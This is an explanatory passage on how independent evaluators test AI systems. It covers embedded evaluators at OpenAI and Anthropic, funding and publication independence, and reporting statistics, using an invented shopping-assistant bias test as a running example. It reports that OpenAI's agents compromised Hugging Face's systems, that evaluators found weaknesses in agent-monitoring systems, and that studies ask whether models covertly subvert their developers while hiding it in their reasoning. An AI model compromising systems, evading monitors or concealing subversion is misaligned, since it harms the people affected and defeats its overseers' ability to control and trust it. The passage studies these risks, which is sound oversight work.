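4. If the owner approves, the code runs on the real data and the evaluator downloads only the agreed answer.

The association could ask how often the assistant recommended the retailer's brand in last month's kettle conversations when a cheaper rival had better reviews. It would receive one percentage and no transcripts. The percentage would show what happened to real shoppers, but it couldn't replace the flip test, because nobody can rerun those conversations with the names swapped.

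OpenMined compares remote querying with two existing methods. At US federal research data centres, researchers work on a secure computer without their own devices and leave without their results, which staff release after a review. This allows varied questions but takes a lot of time and travel. An ordinary API takes less of both, but users can ask only the questions its owner built it to answer. Remote querying lets evaluators write their own questions without travelling.

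Some questions need data from several organisations. The retailer knows which kettles the assistant recommended, and a repair firm may know which ones broke, but neither wants to give the other its customer records. They could both send their data to a secure enclave, a chip that can prove which software it is running. Each company would check the program first and could veto any use of its data. The evaluator would learn whether the recommended kettles broke more often, and neither company would see the other's records.

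The software exists, but the tutorial demonstrates it only on logs of an AI system's use and leaves training data and the model itself to later instalments. The method also has weaknesses that better software can't fix. The owner can refuse an embarrassing question. The owner could also load incomplete data, since proving that the right program ran doesn't show that it used the right records. If a question concerns very few people, even a single percentage can reveal something about one of them.

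European law addresses the first weakness by letting a regulator decide who gets access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a way to get data from very large online platforms and search engines. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to consumer protection, or the measures platforms take against those risks. The regulator in the country where the company is based vets the researchers and makes the request. The company can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide the data. Cen and Alur note that breaking the Act can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

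This is closer to a commissioned test than anything in the AI Act, because the researchers choose the question. But they must tie it to a systemic risk, and a slight preference for one brand of kettle might not qualify. The rule also covers the shopping assistant only if the assistant is part of a sufficiently large platform. Raji and colleagues criticised the rule in 2022 for limiting access to academic researchers. The final text leaves some room for non-profits that carry out scientific research, but the association would probably still need its university laboratory to apply.

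## Who pays, who sets the question and who may publish

An evaluator can have excellent access to a system and still depend on the company that made it. If the retailer opens its training records to the university laboratory but decides what the laboratory looks for, or can block the report, the consumer association gains little from the access. Independence consists of three powers that an evaluator may hold separately: choosing the question, funding the work and publishing the answer.

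The Center for Countering Digital Hate paid for its own test of ChatGPT, set the question and decided what to publish, but it had little more access than a customer. HireVue chose the question, paid ORCAA and set conditions for reading the results. Common Sense Media's institute falls in between, because it takes money from the OpenAI Foundation but published a verdict that OpenAI disputed. Funding linked to a developer therefore doesn't always lead to a lenient report, although one case isn't enough to tell how often it does.

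A developer that chooses the question can get an honest answer to something nobody was worried about. Payment has a subtler influence, because the evaluator may hope for another contract. A developer that controls publication can mislead people even if every test is honest. Suppose the shopping assistant is biased and a good test would detect this 80% of the time, so a single test gives a false all-clear 20% of the time. If the retailer commissions three separate tests and publishes only clean results, it has a 49% chance of getting at least one false all-clear to publish.

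The companies that build the most advanced models used to tightly control what outside testers could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for these testers. OpenAI offered all of them money or free use of its models, regardless of their results, and some declined the money. But OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its contract excerpts treated both the testers' own work and the contract terms as confidential. One excerpt made an exception for non-commercial research on models already available to the public, which was little help to anyone testing a model before its release.

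### Investigating a single incident

In 2026, AI developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, dates the first of these embedded assessments to March of that year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

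The next case was closer to a commissioned test because it concerned a single event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, then investigated how the agents had behaved. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers at first had only two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Charnock and colleagues point out that the researchers couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The three researchers also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

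The investigators could still publish their findings and describe these weaknesses. But OpenAI controlled how long they stayed and what they saw, and its own safeguards were part of what had gone wrong. Such an investigation can also explain one event without showing how often similar events happen.

METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine how the company monitors its agents. Each supplied one researcher. They had deep access to code, documents and some technical staff, and they found several flaws. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had better access but weaker rights to publish, since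 OpenAI could redact sensitive information and they could not independently disclose what it had removed.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

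The argument for testing inside the company is that some risks never appear in the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested a model only shortly before its release, when its developer may already have been using it internally for a long time. Risk can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident.

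Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommend an answer to each. The table compares their recommendations with the terms of one of the agreements that followed in November, as given in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Design question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | What Transluce agreed with OpenAI |
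|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| How do they get information? | The same systems, staff and documents as employees doing similar work | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
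| How long does it last? | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When does it happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | From early December, with a fuller follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed beforehand | Published terms; OpenAI approves the staff |
| What does the public learn? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | A final report with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
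| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government | OpenAI's executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The two columns are closest on the last question. Transluce can raise a concern with the committee directly, and the committee receives the complete, unredacted report. They differ most on time and access. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant requests for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to share that reason. Transluce can only request information, although it will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions.

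Companies have reason to be cautious about on-site evaluators, who will come across trade secrets by accident and take up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, keeping them away from unrelated projects and making them wait before they can join a competitor. They also note that banking and nuclear power already rely on on-site inspections. This shows that companies can operate with inspectors on site, but inspectors in those industries work under laws that AI developers mostly don't face.

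### Minimum conditions for independence

On 18 September, over 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to the companies. It sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
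- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can describe their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests such as security and privacy.
- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and the funding is secure enough to survive such findings.
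- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter doesn't specify who should choose the question. Its call for differing viewpoints could widen the range of questions, but the call is for technical experts, and people affected by a product might pick different problems. The exception for customers' data is reasonable, but it would keep evaluators from seeing the conversations in which ordinary users come to harm.

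On the day the letter came out, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as a partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, examine whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is to have access comparable to an employee's, as Amodei had promised.

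The obvious objection is that Accenture has a commercial interest in a favorable report. It helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when its clients trust the leading models. A harsh report on Anthropic could hurt Accenture's sales and its relationship with Anthropic. The Forum's first condition would rule out an evaluator that does significant other business with the developer, even if nobody had asked the evaluator to soften a finding.

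Accenture has watched companies use AI, so it may notice risks that a small research group would miss. The deal also isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to announce other evaluators. If one of them had no commercial ties to Anthropic and examined the same questions, readers could compare its conclusions with Accenture's.

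### Letting the developer's claims set the question

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas it wanted outsiders to examine and seven principles for how they should work, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a behaviour that users already face, since they could protect themselves if they knew about it.

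Apollo proposed a more specific way to choose the question. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer states its safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them. This makes the work an audit, since there is an existing claim to check. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses four claims about "subversion", which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

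1. Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests don't bring out subversion.
3. Models haven't attempted subversion when OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model did plan subversion, its reasoning would give this away.

A transcript that clearly showed an attempt at subversion could refute the third claim, but clean transcripts can only support it. How strongly they do so depends on the fourth claim. If a model can plan subversion without leaving any sign in its reasoning, OpenAI could have missed an attempt even if every transcript looked clean. The evidence for the second claim also depends on how hard the testers tried. Refuting the fourth claim would therefore weaken the evidence for the second and third without showing that either was false.

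The method makes a company commit to claims that an outsider can prove wrong, and makes it harder for the company to reply that the evaluator misunderstood its aims. But a company can avoid awkward subjects by making no claims about them. If the retailer claimed only that its assistant quotes prices correctly, an evaluator could confirm the claim without finding out about the house brand. An evaluator using this method should at least be free to name important claims that the company declined to make.

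### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems, but the details vary widely.

| Evaluator | Question | Access | Publication |
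|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including anything its own tests missed? | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its training, testing and monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
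| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour? | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning | One report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What is going wrong inside models during training, and how can OpenAI fix it? | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own tools on the models' internals | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

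METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI had also provisionally agreed to let METR examine the monitoring system again. Goodfire has the weakest claim to independence, because it is mainly helping OpenAI to improve its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer, but its main audience is OpenAI, the company it is studying.

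Apollo's publication terms are unusually detailed. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from the reports, but it can't remove a finding for being unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a reward in training encouraged a model to hide its mistakes, Apollo could establish this by finding the reward in the code. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a remark, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule keeps misremembered remarks out of public reports, but it can also keep out true ones that no document supports.

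These rights improve on METR and Redwood's summer pilot, in which the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. The ban on Transluce publishing anything about internal-only models is more serious. Embedded evaluators are there partly to examine models that outsiders can't reach, and the ban keeps those results from everyone except OpenAI and the safety committee.

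### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce, one of OpenAI's partners, says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI fell short of Altman's pledge, because Transluce had no obvious reason to understate the terms it had negotiated.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that the evaluators have narrow scopes and can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She adds that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Access to employees matters because those who work on a model every day may know about problems missing from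 the documentation and can tell evaluators which questions to ask.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but Apollo can't easily check it because it would have to know what was withheld.

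Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators can investigate. It also notes that OpenAI admitted METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face incident, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". He was one of three safety employees OpenAI had since fired. He may therefore have a grievance, but he also knows better than most people what evaluators need.

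OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Some of the restrictions are ordinary security, such as screening visitors for conflicts of interest. Others give OpenAI power over the findings, because an evaluator who can't get a document or speak to an engineer may never discover something to report.

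Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but concludes that the agreements don't meet the original commitment. By late November the arrangements had not been properly tried. Transluce was due to start in early December, and Apollo hadn't announced a start date.

### Four ways to pay

The simplest way to fund six people for four months at OpenAI is for the developer to pay. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The Forum's conditions allow this as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. But an evaluator who collects the full fee for a harsh report can still lose the next contract. Paying before the results are known, as pymetrics did, protects only the report being paid for.

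Evaluators can also use their own money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace. Anthropic was discussing similar pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would fund their own work. An unpaid evaluator can quit without losing income, which strengthens its position in a dispute. However, its donors may have their own views on which risks matter, and a small budget limits how many people it can send. Free computing power also creates some dependence, because a test may need far more than a charity could afford to buy.

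A third possibility is a pooled levy, in which developers pay into a shared fund and a separate body chooses the evaluators. A harsh report on one company then wouldn't cost the evaluator its main source of income. The fund could also help requesters who aren't experts. With €3 million a year, it could pay for 100 tests the size of the consumer association's. But whoever ran the fund would choose among the applications, which would give them much of the power to set the question. Companies with seats on the board might try to influence that choice.

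Public funding avoids linking evaluators directly to the companies but makes them depend on the government. A ministry could cut the budget of an evaluator whose report embarrassed it, or steer the work towards its own priorities. Anthropic says it wants pooled or state funding in the long run. Such funding would suit most requesters better than direct payment, provided the money is guaranteed for several years and the funder can't veto a report. But Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and its plan is still a proposal.

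### Audits under state law and the White House accord

A law can take the choice of question away from the developer without changing who pays. Charnock and colleagues explain that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party every year to audit independently whether they comply with part of the act. That part also requires each developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses third parties to examine catastrophic risks. Because the developer hires the auditor, the auditor has the usual reason to keep its client happy. The audit covers only what the act requires, so a concern about flattery or house brands wouldn't fit unless it involved a breach of those requirements.

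OpenAI and five other technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. A company can meet a loosely worded commitment with a much narrower arrangement than the public expected.

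Information can also become public through the courts, which may make developers more careful about what they show evaluators. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Charnock and colleagues recommend clear procedures for when the law compels an evaluator to disclose information. Without them, a company facing a lawsuit has a strong reason to keep outsiders away from its records.

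### Could the public put a question to an embedded evaluator?

Neither Transluce's published terms nor the Forum's conditions let users put a question to evaluators inside a company. There is a good case for adding this option. If the association finds a bias with its flip test, only someone with access to the training records can tell whether the developer rewarded it. The association might never get that access, but an evaluator already working at the company might find the answer in a few days.

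It would also widen the range of questions. The current agreements focus on models that deceive or work against their developers, which is these evaluators' specialty. These risks could be very serious, but a parent, a job applicant or a shopper usually has other worries. If only developers and safety researchers choose the questions, problems that neither group experiences can go untested for years.

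The main argument against it is that Transluce has six weeks, and each question from the public would leave less time for dangers that might affect far more people. A large campaign could flood the evaluators with copies of one complaint. A competitor could pose as a worried user and ask a question designed to reveal how a model was trained. Redactions might also reduce the answer to a "yes" or "no" that nobody outside could check. And developers might admit fewer evaluators if they thought anybody could direct the investigation.

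Most of these objections apply to accepting questions directly from anyone. An independent body could instead collect concerns, remove duplicates and anything an outsider could test, and pass on two or three each quarter. The developer could object to publishing a trade secret but not to the question. The evaluator would report which questions it answered, which it declined and why, much as Transluce plans to report its requests for access. The association would still run its own flip test on the public product. It would send the evaluator only the question of whether anyone rewarded the assistant for choosing the house brand, which it couldn't answer from outside.

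## Reporting aggregated results

The flip test on 100 pairs of listings gives the consumer association 200 transcripts. Few people will read them all, so the association has to reduce them to a finding that its members can use and outsiders can check. This involves several choices, which can lead to quite different headlines from the same transcripts.

### From transcripts to a number

The evaluator classifies each transcript, combines any repeated runs of the same scenario, and adds up the outcomes. Some transcripts won't fit the main categories, such as those in which the assistant refuses to answer. If an assistant flatters the shopper in 10 of 100 conversations and refuses to answer in another 20, it flatters in 10% of all conversations, or in 12.5% of those in which it gave an answer. Both figures are correct, so the report has to give the counts and explain how the evaluator handled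 the refusals. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for research on AI agents, asks researchers to list the rule behind every published number and the information each rule leaves out.

If a judge model scores flattery from 1 to 10, the evaluator can publish the average score or the elicitation rate, which is the share of transcripts that reach a chosen threshold. One assistant might score between 2 and 4 on every transcript and average 2.8. Another might get a 1 on 80 transcripts and a 10 on the other 20, which also averages 2.8. With a threshold of 7, their elicitation rates are 0% and 20%. The rate is usually more useful to someone choosing an assistant, but it misses changes below the threshold, such as an update that raises every score from 2 to 6. A small chart of how many transcripts got each score would reveal both problems.

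A rate also treats all failures above the threshold alike. For a concern such as medical advice, the evaluator should count minor, serious and dangerous failures separately. If the evaluator instead multiplies frequency by severity to get a single index, enough slightly careless answers can outweigh one that could kill somebody. People also disagree about how many careless answers equal a potentially fatal one, and readers can't see that disagreement from the index.

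### What an average hides

Suppose a charity tests a chatbot for dangerous advice in 200 scenarios and finds 10 failures, a rate of 5%. In 20 of the scenarios, the user is a minor. These invented results look very different once the charity separates them:

| Scenarios | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 10 | 5% | 3% to 9% |
| The 20 with a minor | 9 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
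| The other 180 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3% |

The overall rate of 5% doesn't describe either group. Readers can't tell this from its interval, because the upper limit is 9% and the rate for minors is five times that. The overall rate also depends on how many minors the charity included. If minors made up 2% of users, the same chatbot would fail about 1.4% of the time, and if they made up 30%, about 14%.

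Breaking results down by group increases the risk of false alarms. An evaluator who checks 20 unrelated groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. The charity should therefore name the groups it cares about before the test and give each one enough scenarios. A pattern in a group that nobody named needs a fresh test. Nine of ten failures falling in a tenth of the scenarios is far too uneven to be chance, but most unexpected patterns are less clear.

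General benchmarks have the same problem, because one score often combines several sets of questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that traces a score back to the questions it covers. In the paper's example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced section of one 500-question version, as published by one organisation. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in the paper's collection, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time.

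### Comparisons and uncertainty

A comparison between systems is fair only if they took the same test in the same way. The model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a general-knowledge benchmark with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another. Even an identical test can hide differences between systems if it is too easy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI asked for one correct answer per question. When the test's designers asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

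The interval belongs in the same sentence as the result, since readers tend to remember the first number they see. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. However, two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question and publish an interval for the difference itself.

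The report should also explain what the interval covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance. For example, a system's score on 100 particular questions is more certain than a prediction of its score on similar questions. A flattery report also needs a separate line on how often the judge model agreed with people, because the interval doesn't cover the judge's mistakes.

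### Why evaluators publish totals

Evaluators publish totals instead of transcripts for three reasons, each of which makes the result harder to check.

Chats that users donate contain private information, unlike the messages in the flip test, which the evaluator wrote. If a report therefore gives only totals, readers can't tell whether they would have called the same conversations flattery. Privacy can also prevent a useful breakdown. If only three of the donors were minors, publishing their results separately might identify one of them, but merging them with the adults' results could hide the kind of problem that the charity found.

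The second reason is secrecy, since later models may train on published scenarios. ISED recommends keeping some scenarios private, and says this reduces the risk substantially only if the private share is large. The private scenarios also serve as a control, since a model that does much better on the published ones has probably trained on them. But readers can't judge whether the private scenarios were realistic or nearly instructed the model to fail.

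Totals are also easier to read. This reason costs the least, because the evaluator can put everything else in an appendix.

ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. The association could publish ten transcripts and give all 200 to a trusted reviewer. Someone other than the evaluator should draw the ten at random, because a campaigner would be tempted to pick the most shocking ones and a company the most flattering. If failures are rare, the sample should include a few transcripts from each outcome and note how common each outcome was. The published transcripts help readers understand the scenarios, but ten are too few to confirm a count of 18.

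A reviewer can confirm an aggregated result by recounting the outcomes and rescoring some of the transcripts, and can sign a statement of what they checked. The public then has to trust the reviewer, who should have no stake in the result.

Transcripts can also expose mistakes that don't show up in a total. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran some tests from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, and compared their results with the official records. On one reasoning test, the official scores for the model Pythia were zero, while theirs were low but above zero. The official transcripts contained empty answers. A reader who saw only the zero could have concluded that Pythia couldn't do the task, when it hadn't produced an answer.

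### Audit Cards and STREAM

*Audit Cards* proposes a checklist of background information that readers need to interpret a result. It covers who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. The researchers applied the checklist to 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators.

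| Information | Reports that included it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 of 20 |
| Evaluators' access or resources | 7 of 20 |
| A way for the public to send feedback or corrections | 5 of 20 |
| Whether anyone reviewed the report before publication | 4 of 20 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 of 20 |
| How the organisation chose evaluators, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 of 20 |
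| What would make the result out of date | 0 of 20 |

Even the three reports that included information on selection and contracts mostly covered the people who supplied human scores for comparison, not the evaluators. These gaps matter because most readers can't repeat a test and have to judge it partly by who ran it and under what terms. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies the researchers also reviewed, only two required or recommended disclosing the evaluators' access and resources.

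The checklist measures how openly a report describes a test. A report that states nobody reviewed it, and explains why, gets full marks for the item on review.

STREAM has the same limit but calls for more technical detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is written for benchmarks that measure whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, the way the evaluator drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the comparison with people or another baseline, and the interpretation. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. All the information has to be in one document so that readers don't need to piece it together.

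Many of the criteria would suit the association's report. It would have to give the number of scenarios, the exact version tested, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It would also have to show a sample item and answer and say whether the sample is typical. STREAM also calls for the report to state what result would have led to the opposite conclusion, and whether the evaluator decided this in advance. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can show it to an independent body and print that body's statement.

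Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against its 23 criteria. By their count, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how the testers had prompted the model, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The comparison shows what companies had been leaving out, but because all three reports came out before STREAM, it can't show whether companies ignored the standard.

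### A shared format for results

Every Eval Ever is a file format and public database that addresses a more basic problem, which is that evaluators store their results in incompatible ways. Each record has sections for who ran the test and where the result came from, which model they tested and how they accessed it, what settings they used, and what the scores mean. The last section helps prevent misreadings, since a score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language but poor on a programming test. An optional file holds the individual prompts and answers.

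Contributors can leave fields blank, so the project can include old results and show how much information is missing. Averaged across the 31 formats the project had collected, 100% of records named the model, but only 23% gave the setting that controls the randomness of its answers, and 30% gave the sample size behind an uncertainty estimate.

Nobody can quietly replace a record once the project has accepted it. Contributors publish corrections and retractions alongside the original, and conflicting results stay visible. This would suit a commissioned test well, because a developer couldn't make an embarrassing result disappear and the association couldn't silently change its own. But the format works best for text-based tests of single models, so it may miss parts of a shopping app outside the model.

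Of the three, only Every Eval Ever is clearly in use. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich help lead it, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that it contains about 230,000 results. Ghosh and colleagues use its records in their own tool. The number of results overstates adoption by developers, because volunteers can convert a company's published scores without the company's involvement. There is little evidence that evaluators have adopted Audit Cards or STREAM, although experts from AI companies advised on STREAM. Ghosh and colleagues say that most proposed reporting formats have not been put into practice, partly because filling in another form takes work.

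Official guidance is also incomplete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 whose section on analysing and reporting results covers only automated benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document does not cover how to interpret results or how to test the way a system tends to behave, which is what the association is testing.

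### Notice and the right of reply

Developers should see a report before the public does, because they may know something that changes its meaning. OpenAI objected that the testers of ChatGPT for Teens hadn't allowed for a three-hour delay in parental alerts. If the two sides had settled this before publication, parents would have had a clearer answer. Reed and colleagues sent their draft assessments to the three companies' safety teams and considered any disagreements before finishing them.

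The association gives the retailer two weeks to correct errors of fact. It should send the method, the counts and a few transcripts, but withhold most of the scenarios so that the retailer can't tune the assistant to them. The association should print the retailer's reply with the report and list any changes it made in response. STREAM similarly asks evaluators to describe notable disagreements over what the results mean. If the retailer doesn't answer in time, the association publishes the report with a note saying so.

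The retailer may fix the assistant during the two weeks. This helps shoppers, but it doesn't make the original finding wrong. The association can publish the finding with its dates and add that the retailer says it has made a change.

### Testing the fix

The evaluator needs new pairs of the same kind to check the change, in case the retailer has trained the assistant on the old ones. A small retest can easily be inconclusive. Suppose 100 new pairs give 9 shifts towards the retailer and 6 away from it, a net skew of 3 points instead of 12. The interval runs from about −5 to 11 points, so the retailer would be wrong to say the retest shows that the bias has gone. The improvement of 9 points is also uncertain, and could be anything from a 3-point rise in the skew to a 21-point fall. The association would need several hundred pairs to say with confidence that a fix of this size had worked.

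The two sides should therefore agree in advance on what counts as fixed, how many pairs the retest needs and who pays for it. They should also rerun some ordinary shopping questions, because an assistant that now avoids the retailer's products altogether would pass a test for favouritism but still give bad advice.

### When a result expires

A result describes the system on the days of the test. *Audit Cards* recommends stating what would make the result obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model, a change to another part of the system, or a new use. An outsider often can't see these changes, so the association can also set an expiry date and rerun a few dozen private pairs each month. Such a small sample would miss a subtle change in the assistant's behavior, but it could show a large one.

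The report should stay online after it expires, with the date at the top. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Evaluation Cards, lets anyone who gives a source report a wrong number on its site, and it keeps a history of corrections. A charity could do much the same with an email address and a list of changes.

### A specimen report

The association's report could fit on one page. The details are invented, and the results come from the 100-pair test.

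| Does the shopping assistant favour the retailer's own brand? | |
|---|---|
| Finding | Yes, in this test. When two products suited the shopper about equally well, the retailer's name made the assistant more likely to recommend a product. The net skew was 12 points in 100 pairs, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 21. |
| Counts | The choice followed the retailer's name in 18 pairs and the rival's in 6. In the other 76, the assistant picked the same listing both times. These numbers are too small to compare types of product. |
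| System | The assistant in the retailer's phone app, version 8.2, as a new customer in one country saw it from 1 to 14 February 2027. The app does not name its model. |
| Method | A shopper pasted in two listings for household goods and asked which to buy. The evaluator ran each pair twice, in new conversations, with only the brand names exchanged. A program counted the picks. The association registered the definition and analysis before the test. |
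| Threshold for alarm | Not settled. The threshold is a 10-point gap between this assistant and two others in the share of answers that pick the retailer's name. The evaluator has not yet tested the other two. Here the share was 56%, which is 6 points above an even split. |
| Not tested | Catalogue search, the assistant's questions to shoppers, open requests, repeat orders, voice use, returning customers and other countries. The test does not show what caused the skew, whether anyone intended it or whether shoppers paid more. |
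| Independence | The association asked the question and paid the university laboratory that ran the test. Neither takes money from the retailer or its competitors. |
| Checks | A statistician at another university recounted all 200 transcripts and drew the ten in the appendix at random. The rest stay private until after the retest. |
| Retailer's reply | The retailer had two weeks to respond. It says that shoppers trust its brand and that the assistant may reflect this. The test cannot rule that out. |
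| Expiry | 31 July 2027, or earlier if the retailer announces a new model or changes how the assistant recommends products. |

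## Targeted tests compared with broad evaluations

The association's one-page report wouldn't show whether the same assistant also encouraged a customer's delusions or helped a stalker find an address. A broad evaluation might, because it tests for dozens of behaviours, but it can't test each one as closely as the association tested the choice between two kettles.

### How Petri explores a model

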